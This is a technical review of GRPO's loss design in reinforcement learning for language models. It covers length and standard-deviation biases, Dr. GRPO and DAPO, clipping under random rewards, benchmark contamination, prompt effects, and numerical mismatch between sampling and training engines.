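The dispute is about whether to divide by the standard deviation and by n_i. Both divisions appear in GRPO's published formula, so neither is an implementation detail of GRPO.

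### Length bias

In the example group, half the answers are right, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The table compares the weight GRPO gives each token with the weight it would get if every answer's loss were divided by the same constant, here 1,000.

| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token, divided by length | Weight per token, divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
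| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 100 tokens. Correct answers likewise get a larger boost per token when they are short. Training therefore favors longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones.

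The gradients of an answer's token log-probabilities add up to the gradient of the whole answer's log-probability, so dividing the loss by length is equivalent to dividing the answer's advantage by length. The baseline then becomes the group's mean reward divided by the answer's length, n_i, so it differs between short and long answers. If we treat the whole answer as one action, this baseline depends on the action, and GRPO omits the correction term that such a baseline requires.

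The bias doesn't necessarily make answers longer on average. If the four kinds of answer in the table are equally common, the push towards short right answers and the push away from short wrong ones cancel, and only the length gap between right and wrong answers grows. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that positive and negative contributions in GRPO roughly balance, so the length bias has little effect there. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a later method that computes one probability ratio for a whole answer and clips many more tokens.

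### Difficulty bias

Dividing by the standard deviation scales the centered rewards for all answers to a question by the same factor, but that factor differs between questions. If the model solves a question one time in eight, the standard deviation is 0.331, so the factor is about 3.0. If it solves a question half the time, the factor is 2.0. The division therefore increases the harder question's weight relative to the other by about 1.5 times. A question that the model solves seven times in eight gets the same increase.

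*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is the largest possible difference for groups of eight with rewards of 0 or 1. With 64 answers per question, the same calculation gives a factor of up to about 4.

The hard question gets extra weight but doesn't necessarily dominate the update. Without either division, the gradient is σ²Δs, where σ is the standard deviation and Δs is the difference between the average log-probability gradients of right and wrong answers. Dividing by σ leaves σΔs, the form that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses to compare the methods.

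| Share of right answers | σ | Size of the update without the division (σ²) | Size with the division (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

For the same Δs, the hardest question has 44% of the influence of the easiest one without the division and 66% with it.

Graded rewards can cause a worse distortion. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, warns that nearly identical rewards can produce disproportionately large advantages. For example, if four answers score 0.99 and four score 1.00, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four answers were wrong and four were right.

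### The same division in PPO code

Liu and colleagues also read the PPO loss in five open-source code bases for training language models: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. All five divided the loss by the length of the answer. PPO's objective gives every sampled token equal weight, so in these code bases the division is an implementation detail that contradicts the formula.

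Liu and colleagues say the mismatch is older than GRPO, though that can't be true of all five programs, since SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero date from 2025. They suspect that programmers carried the averaging step over from pretraining, where software packs text into blocks of a fixed length and averages the loss over each block, which helps numerical stability. Because the blocks are the same length, averaging only rescales the gradient. Answers in reinforcement learning vary in length, so averaging over each answer changes their relative weights.

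The SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero projects used PPO and also saw answers grow longer, but the shared division gave their code the same length bias. Their results are therefore weaker evidence that the growth doesn't depend on GRPO.

Some statements of the formula now include the division by response length. Carrino and colleagues, for example, write PPO's objective for language models this way, so a reader who checked the code against their version would find no mismatch.

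### What the correction changed

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", removes both divisions. In the code, Liu and colleagues divide by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the program allows, instead of the answer's length. They compared Dr. GRPO with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, using training questions from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

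With both methods, answers at first grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. A second comparison, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining, showed the same difference in length.

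Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of either. Dividing by length is the more plausible cause of the long wrong answers, since the standard deviation is the same for every answer in a group.

The paper also reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO solved 43.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, a record for its size at the time. It gives no score for the same recipe with standard GRPO, so the record is not evidence that Dr. GRPO improves accuracy.

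### Growing length and growing reasoning

If part of the growth in length comes from the loss, length is a poor measure of reasoning. But the bias can't easily explain all of it. Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-R1-Zero and to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which its training started, and measured the average length of the answers as text strings:

| Answers | Before reinforcement learning | After | Growth |
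|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

Among correct answers, length bias favors short ones, yet correct answers grew by as large a factor as incorrect ones. This may be partly because the trained model solves harder questions, which need longer answers. Training that lengthens incorrect answers could also lengthen correct ones, since the same parameters produce both. Still, the similar growth suggests that longer reasoning helped R1-Zero or that something other than length bias lengthened its answers.

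The gap in length between correct and incorrect answers is also weak evidence for the bias. It existed before reinforcement learning, and Liu and colleagues attribute it to harder questions, which produce both longer answers and more mistakes.

They also looked at self-reflection, such as a model writing that it should recheck a step. DeepSeek-V3-Base already did this before reinforcement learning. For R1-Zero, they took questions on which it had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate than the others. Reflection might still help the model explore during training, which this comparison doesn't test.

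### Whether removing the divisions improves accuracy

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, tested Dr. GRPO on a different task. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching and reading the web, with another language model judging the answers. Over three runs, Dr. GRPO had no clear advantage over GRPO.

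Replacing GRPO with RLOO raised the score. RLOO is a simpler policy-gradient method that omits both of GRPO's divisions and makes only one update per batch, so the data always comes from the current policy. Since removing the divisions alone hadn't helped, Wan and colleagues attribute the gain to this fresh data. They don't explain why the divisions mattered so little.

RLOO also produced longer outputs than GRPO, although RLOO doesn't divide the loss by length. On this task, a longer output can mean that the model read more web pages, so outputs may grow because the extra length is useful.

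Ge and colleagues argue that dividing by the standard deviation helps because it adapts the step size to curvature, the rate at which the slope of the expected reward changes as the parameters move. A large step can overshoot where curvature is high. For a simplified policy, they prove that the curvature of a question's expected reward is at most a constant times p(1 − p), where p is the probability of solving the question and p(1 − p) is the variance of the reward. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives larger steps on questions where curvature is lower.

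They also prove a faster convergence bound for GRPO than for the unnormalized method when the standard deviation of rewards, averaged over questions and training steps, is below 0.4. A question that the model solves 20% or 80% of the time has a standard deviation of exactly 0.4. The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per question and no interference between questions. In their experiments, gradients for different questions were nearly independent at the start of training but became less so later.

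To test the prediction, they kept the group mean as the baseline and changed only the divisor. The table gives final accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three seeds. The first three columns are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the last is for a 7-billion-parameter model on training questions, 68% of which it could already solve. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

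| Divisor | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 | 7B, mostly solved questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's standard deviation | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 | 85.9 ± 0.6 |
| Batch's standard deviation | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 | 85.4 ± 0.6 |
| None | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 | 86.1 ± 0.6 |

On the smaller model, dividing by the group's standard deviation gave the best result in all three columns. Unequal tuning probably doesn't explain this, because every method used the learning rate that worked best without the division. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the three methods were indistinguishable. Ge and colleagues explain that this model still gave both right and wrong answers to only a few questions, and those were of similar difficulty, so there was little to reweight. In a single run on harder questions, the 7-billion-parameter model also did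 better with the division.

The optimizer helps explain why the effects are small. AdamW largely cancels any constant factor in the gradient, so dividing by the standard deviation would change almost nothing if it were the same for every question. The division mainly affects how much weight questions get relative to each other, and with groups of eight, those weights differ by at most a factor of 1.5.

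These results are consistent with the claim that the division is biased. As Liu and colleagues say, the average update differs from the gradient of expected reward, but training with a biased update can still reach a high reward sooner. If a model can eventually solve every question, the weight on each question mainly affects how quickly the model learns it. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives a related argument for the division. With raw rewards, the amount a model can learn from a question is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), so it shrinks for very easy and very hard questions. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this amount about equal across questions.

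*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) best separates the effects of dividing by length and dividing by the standard deviation. Hou trained OLMo-2, a 1-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K for 80 steps with two seeds. One variant replaced the division by length with a constant, and another, Dr. GRPO, also dropped the division by the standard deviation. Two more changed the baseline or the divisor. The four averages ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, while the two seeds of a single variant differed by up to 1.8 points.

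Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4%, against 52.6% for a single run of standard GRPO. This lead is too small to establish an advantage. The set-up also limited how much length bias could affect the results, because answers in the standard runs averaged only about 106 to 136 tokens. The null result may not carry over to models that write thousands of tokens.

### DAPO and how to average the loss

DAPO, a 2025 successor to GRPO, keeps the division by the standard deviation but averages the clipped terms over all the tokens in a group:

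$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} c_{i,t}}{n_1+n_2+\dots+n_G}$$

DAPO's averaging gives every token in a group the same weight, which is 1/1,100 in a group with one answer of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. This removes length bias within the group but not between groups, because a token counts for less when the answers to its question are long. Dr. GRPO removes both biases by dividing by a constant. *Learning When to Think* (2026) uses DAPO's averaging to train a model with a brief mode and a long one, because GRPO's averaging would weaken the updates to the long mode, which handles the hardest problems.

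In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) see a drawback in averaging over tokens. If half the answers are right and average 500 tokens, while the wrong half average 1,000, the wrong answers get twice the total weight. They call this a bias, but in a different sense from Liu and colleagues. The ordinary policy gradient also sums over all tokens, so it has the same imbalance, yet it is correct on average. The imbalance could still make training less stable.

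Their alternative averages the loss over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, then weights each average by the number of answers in its group. They compared the three rules with everything else fixed, on two models and two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average percent accuracy over six benchmarks, first at its peak and then at the end of training.

| Training set and model | Average within each answer | Average over all tokens | Balanced |
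|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

No averaging rule is best in every setting. The scores for GRPO's and DAPO's rules differ by 0.2 to 2.7 points, and which rule is ahead varies from case to case. Huang and colleagues conclude that averaging over tokens suits the larger model, whose answers vary more in length, and that averaging within answers suits the smaller one. The scores fit this only loosely, since each model has one comparison that goes the other way. The balanced rule has the best final score in three of the four settings, but the published scores have no error margins. Accuracy also fell by 1.0 to 5.2 points between the peak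 and the end of training, so when training stopped mattered at least as much as the averaging rule.

Huang and colleagues note that averaging the loss over tokens is now the default in verl, one of the five codebases that had divided it by answer length. They also cite *Tricks or Traps?* (2025), an empirical study of common training heuristics, as evidence that many such choices have subtle effects.

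DAPO's name refers to two other changes. One sets separate lower and upper limits for ratio clipping. The other, dynamic sampling, selects groups that contain both right and wrong answers, so that every group contributes to the update. Lian trained models on Countdown, a number puzzle, and got the best overall results from DAPO with dynamic sampling switched off.

### Clipping and the group baseline

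Carrino and colleagues removed other parts of GRPO. They trained three small models on 1,800 GSM8K questions, with eight answers per question. One variant, RGRA, drops the probability ratio and its clipping. Another excludes answers that score below the group's mean. A third, plain REINFORCE, uses the raw reward without subtracting the mean or dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows average accuracy on five English mathematics benchmarks.

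| Model | Untrained | GRPO | No ratio or clipping (RGRA) | Above-average answers only | Raw rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 19.8 | 25.6 | 26.5 | 17.0 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 32.8 | 37.3 | 38.3 | 35.7 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 17.2 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 19.8 | 19.0 |

(The untrained Llama average is recalculated from the five benchmark scores, because the paper's figure of 13.4 doesn't match them.)

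Carrino and colleagues conclude that clipping is unnecessary, while the group-relative advantage and negative feedback are essential. The results for the two Qwen models support this better than those for Llama, where all four methods finish within 1.2 points of one another. The experiment also doesn't test either of GRPO's two disputed divisions separately, because RGRA keeps both and the raw-reward variant drops the standard deviation and the mean together.

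RGRA's formula uses answers from the current policy, so clipping would have no effect except through numerical differences between the sampling and training software. Hou tested the opposite case by splitting each batch of 256 answers into 32 successive updates, so the last update used data from a much older policy.

| Treatment of old data | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 48.1% | 49.1% |
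| Probability ratio without clipping | 48.0% | 46.3% |
| Probability ratio with GRPO's clipping | 53.8% | 52.1% |
| GSPO's ratio for the whole answer, with clipping | 52.3% | 53.1% |

The run on fresh data scored 52.6%, so both clipped versions lost essentially nothing, while the unclipped ones lost 3.5 to 6.3 points. This fits the earlier evidence that clipping protects PPO from extreme ratios when it reuses data. The result also makes it less certain that fresh data explains RLOO's lead in the experiments by Wan and colleagues, although a web-search agent may be more sensitive to old data than a small model doing grade-school arithmetic.

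### The prompt can matter more than the loss

The prompt had the largest effect in Hou's experiments. With instructions but no worked examples, the untrained model solved 0.08% of GSM8K questions. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight answers contain no right answer, so only about 40 groups in a run of 6,400 would provide any training signal. Adding three worked examples raised the starting accuracy to 18.3%, and about 80% of groups then contained both right and wrong answers.

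A prompt can also inflate the measured gain by lowering the starting score. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with Dr. GRPO under three prompt templates, the fixed text that surrounds each question. With suitable training questions, all three reached an average of about 40% on the benchmarks, but they started from very different scores:

| Template | Before training | After training | Apparent gain |
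|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's | 7.9% | about 40% | about 32 points |
| Qwen-Math's | 24.2% | about 40% | about 16 points |
| None | 33.1% | about 40% | about 7 points |

With the R1 template, most of the apparent gain came from recovering ability that the model already showed when it saw the question alone.

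## Random rewards: whether clipping caused the gain

An explanation that credits a gain to an implementation detail can also be wrong. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards marked correct answers. The researchers suspected that GRPO's ratio clipping caused the gain from random rewards. Clipping is part of GRPO's published formula, where it is meant only to stabilize training. Other groups have since credited the gain to test questions in the model's pretraining data, to a prompt that lowered the starting score, or to chance.

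### Five rewards and ten models

Shao and colleagues kept the training questions and settings fixed and changed only the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% each time.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | its result is right | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its result is the untrained model's most common one in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong | its result matches a majority result known to be wrong | 24.1 |
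| Random | a virtual coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in the box for the final result | 13.8 |

The random reward carries no information, unlike the wrong labels, which may still carry some because many are close to the right result. Yet it produced gains of 15 to 20 points when the chance of a reward was 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001. At 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 answers include a rewarded answer, or roughly one group in each batch of 64 questions.

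Of the other nine models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also gained from random rewards, but more slowly. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every reward except the random one. Both OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards. The four Llama models generally gained little or got worse with uninformative rewards.

These gains are not very precise. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an account by one of the co-authors, gives earlier gains for the same model of 15.8 points with random rewards and 19.8 with the format reward. Two weeks later, random rewards had the larger gain.

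### How clipping could favor likely tokens

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a random reward gives every answer an advantage that averages zero. The unclipped policy gradient therefore averages zero. This holds even when most of the answers are right, because the penalties on right answers cancel the rewards for them on average.

Clipping upsets this balance. At a probability ratio of 1.3, only negative advantages still have a gradient, so the average update lowers the token's probability. At a ratio of 0.7, only positive advantages do, and the average update raises it. Shao and colleagues derive the general form:

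$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta J] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}\begin{cases} +\nabla_\theta \rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\epsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon \le \rho \le 1+\epsilon \\ -\nabla_\theta \rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\epsilon \end{cases}$$

Here μ is the chance of a positive advantage times its average size. With random rewards, clipping pulls each token's probability back towards its old value.

Clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. With ε = 0.2, a token with an old probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pushes it down. But clipping pushes down a token with an old probability of 0.02 as soon as its probability passes 0.024. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping keeps unlikely tokens from gaining much probability, so the policy concentrates on what it already tends to write.

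Their example leaves out how easily a token reaches each limit. The network gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the other scores stay fixed, the unlikely token reaches its upper limit when its score rises by 0.19, and its lower limit of 0.016 when its score falls by 0.23. Random drift will cross the upper limit a little more often, so clipping lowers the token's probability on balance. The likely token's score would have to fall by 0.98 to reach its lower limit of 0.68, so clipping seldom affects it directly, and its probability rises mostly because the probabilities of unlikely tokens fall.

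Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) analyze the two clipping limits separately in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. Under random rewards, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. This holds for policies that put most of their probability on a few tokens, as pretrained language models do, but not for every policy.

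### Why more of the same behavior could raise accuracy

Making a model's likely behavior even more likely helps only if that behavior is better than the alternatives. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, an increase roughly half as large as the one measured.

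Shao and colleagues also directly tested how writing code affected accuracy. They made the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points. Llama models didn't normally write code here, and one OLMo2 model wrote it in 98.0% of answers but did worse with it than without. The same clipping bias could therefore help only some model families.

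Writing code can't be the only behavior that contributes to the gain, because the gain on MATH-500 was just as large when the researchers withheld the wrong-label reward from any answer containing Python.

### Runs with clipping disabled

The standard program collects 1,024 answers and then makes eight updates with 128 answers each. Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways: they deleted it from the loss, used all 1,024 answers in a single update, or collected only 128 answers at a time. In the last two versions every ratio is 1, so there is nothing to clip. With clipping, accuracy rose by about 21 points. Without it, none of the three versions improved reliably over 650 steps, and their use of code didn't rise as it did with clipping.

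Runs with more seeds weakened this result. Deleting clipping from the loss was the only change that isolated its effect, but outcomes varied enormously, and some runs reached high accuracy. The single-update versions were much steadier, but they made only an eighth as many updates, which could itself explain why they changed less.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared whole algorithms instead. With random rewards, RLOO and REBEL, two methods without clipping, left the performance of Qwen2.5-Math-7B roughly unchanged. GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another. They also tested a simpler problem with two equally good actions and no language model. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while the plain policy gradient did not.

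The two-action result supports the claim that GRPO favors likely actions. Clipping is a more plausible cause of this drift than GRPO's division of advantages by their standard deviation, because random advantages average zero with or without that division. The language-model runs are less favorable to Shao and colleagues, because a bias that reliably raised accuracy should not have lowered it with another seed.

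### Test questions in the pretraining data

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen2.5's training data included the benchmark. They gave models the first 60% of each question's text and counted how often the models reproduced the rest exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
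| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model, it answered 2.0% correctly. This is strong evidence that the MATH-500 questions were in its pretraining data.

To test training without this problem, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions and trained the same model on them. Correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding only incorrect answers quickly damaged the model. Results from Shao and colleagues are consistent with this. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but the gains from uninformative rewards mostly vanished on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model.

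Contamination explains why the model had memorized answers to recall, but not why updates from random rewards would make it recall them. Clipping could explain that, so the two explanations are compatible. The arithmetic experiment changed the skill being tested as well as the contamination, because evaluating a long expression is different from solving a word problem. A model can also know a type of question without having memorized the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when someone changes the numbers in benchmark questions, which led Interconnects to suggest that it had trained on near-copies of those questions.

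*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the retrieval of memorized answers to particular layers of the network. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what the analysis is meant to establish, since a model could also start getting a question right by writing code more often.

### Low starting scores

Part of the gain may be an artifact of the prompt, as in Liu and colleagues' comparison of templates. Shao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy with five prompts before training it on random rewards. The last column subtracts each score from 70.8%, the accuracy after training on random rewards with Qwen's default prompt.

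| Prompt | Untrained accuracy | Gain left to explain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 21.4 |
| A short label, "Math Problem" | 55.8% | 15.0 |
| From an evaluation study, "Sober" | 61.6% | 9.2 |
| From SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 7.6 |
| Placeholder text | 68.8% | 2.0 |

The placeholder text is meaningless Latin, but *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that it beat every existing prompt tested. Measured from the score with this prompt, random rewards add almost nothing, while correct rewards still add 9.7 points. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of training, because other irrelevant prompts didn't always help and this one stands out partly because it did well on these 500 questions. But even the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt removes nearly two-thirds of the gain.

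Wu and colleagues also found that, without the chat template, the untrained model scored about as well as the trained ones. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported starting scores well below those in Qwen's own releases or standardized evaluations. In several of the papers, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when it is measured properly.

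The placeholder text scored higher than the "Sober" prompt, even though it produced readable answers less often (84.1% of the time, compared with 93.1%). The prompt's effect is therefore not only to get the model to present its answer in the required form. Like contamination, a poor prompt leaves accuracy for training to recover, but this doesn't show which part of the update recovers it.

### Later runs that contradict the clipping account

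Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) most directly challenge the claim that clipping caused the gain in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They repeated the random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same main settings, several times with clipping and several times without. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average, and at most 0.2%.

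In their measurements, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, as the theory predicts. But accuracy improved in both conditions, so lower entropy can't be necessary for the gain. This conflicts with the view of Park and colleagues that falling entropy consistently drives gains from random rewards. Clipping wasn't sufficient for a gain either. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model on harder questions from past AIME contests, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

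They also calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. This argument is weaker than their experiments because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part is noise, and its sum grows with the square root of the number of updates. A correction that always pushed in the same direction would grow in proportion to the number of updates, so even if it were 17 times smaller, it would match the noise after 17², or 289, updates. A 300-step run in the original study made about 2,400 updates. The real correction is surely less consistent, but its small size doesn't rule it out as a cause of the gain.

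Chen and colleagues argue that contamination doesn't explain the gain either. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers improved with random rewards, both with and without clipping. Without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, then collapsed when its gradients exploded. The effect therefore isn't confined to Qwen, but it may still depend on contamination, because Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of contamination on MATH-500. Their better evidence is that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not achieve similar gains, so contamination alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce them.

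The paper's own explanation is that strong models lose less from random labels. If n of G answers are right, correct labels give those answers a total centered reward of n(G − n)/G, and random labels reduce it to zero on average. For 16 answers, the average loss is therefore 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. But it is also 1.75 when only two are right, so the formula doesn't separate strong models from weak ones. It may help explain why scores fluctuate less in strong models, but it doesn't explain why they would rise.

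### Where the dispute stands

GRPO's clipping appears to favor likely outputs when rewards are random. Whether this caused the gain in accuracy is unresolved, and the runs by Chen and colleagues are evidence against it. Explanations based on contamination and prompts have better support, but they concern how much accuracy was available to recover. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, likewise link divergent results to how well a model already fits the task.

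Shao and colleagues, who ran the original study, have become more confident that clipping caused the gain. In June 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract they revised in February 2026, they present clipping bias as the explanation and add that such gains don't reflect genuine improvements in capability.

A convincing test would keep eight updates per batch, switch the upper and lower limits on and off separately, and use many seeds for each combination. If clipping causes the gain by favoring likely tokens, the gain should appear with the upper limit alone but not with the lower limit alone. Running the same combinations with a good prompt and on questions newer than the model would show whether any gain remains when there is less for training to recover.

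Random rewards are also useful as a control. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that tests of new training methods include random rewards and models from several families. This control can also expose a broken grader. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score could still rise if a bug made rewards unrelated to correctness, so the rise alone is no evidence that the grader works.

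## Numerical differences between sampling and training software

The formulas for PPO and GRPO assume that the policy being trained wrote the answers it learns from. In most systems for language models, an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang writes the answers quickly, and a separate training engine such as FSDP or Megatron computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, so in exact arithmetic they would give every token the same probability. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that in practice the probabilities differ, and that for a few tokens vLLM's probability was 1 while FSDP's was 0.

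The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{sample}}}\left[\hat A(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{train}}(y)\right]$$

where y is a whole answer, π_sample is the policy as the inference engine computes it, and π_train is the same policy as the training engine computes it. The published formula has π_train in both places. The data are therefore "off-policy": they come from a different policy than the formula assumes, although nobody chose this and no single line of code looks wrong.

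Small differences can compound, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the training engine gives each token 0.999 times the probability that the inference engine gives it. Over 2,000 tokens, the ratio for the whole answer is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.135, so the inference engine generates this answer about seven times as often as the training engine's policy would. If half the ratios were 0.999 and half were 1.001, the product would be about 0.999 and the mismatch would be negligible. The effect therefore depends on whether the differences are mostly in the same direction, and on the few tokens with extreme ratios.

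### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The two engines use different kernels (the small programs that run on a GPU), which often add the same numbers in different orders.

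An inference engine can also produce different outputs from the same input. Many kernels change the order of addition with the batch size, which on a shared server depends on how many other requests arrive at the same time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to one prompt about Richard Feynman from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With kernels that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test on a smaller model.

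The number format determines how large each rounding error is. Two 16-bit formats are common:

| | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for precision | 10 | 7 |
| Bits for range | 5 | 8 |
| Next number above 1 | 1.00098 | 1.0078 |
| Largest number | about 65,500 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

BF16 rounds 1.003 to 1, while FP16 stores it as about 1.0029. But an intermediate value of 70,000 exceeds FP16's range and becomes infinite. BF16 became the standard for pretraining because its wide range makes such failures rare.

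Rounding does more harm in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer sends a token to only a few of its subnetworks ("experts"), because a tiny difference can change which experts the layer picks. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a small Qwen model with 24 such layers. On average, the sampling and training engines picked different experts in 3.7 layers per token. Their log-probabilities for likely next tokens differed by more than 0.5, a factor of about 1.6 in probability, in 9.9% of cases, compared with 0.003% in an ordinary ("dense") model. Even when the engines picked the same experts in all 24 layers, the share was 4.5%, possibly because they had picked different experts for earlier tokens.

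Some differences between sampling and training software have causes other than rounding. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists several, including inference engines that return different probabilities from the ones they sampled with, and programs that convert an answer to text and then back into a different sequence of tokens. Programmers can fix these without changing the arithmetic.

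### Correcting the mismatch with importance weights

Importance sampling corrects for data from the wrong policy by multiplying each answer's gradient by

$$w(y)=\prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{sample}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

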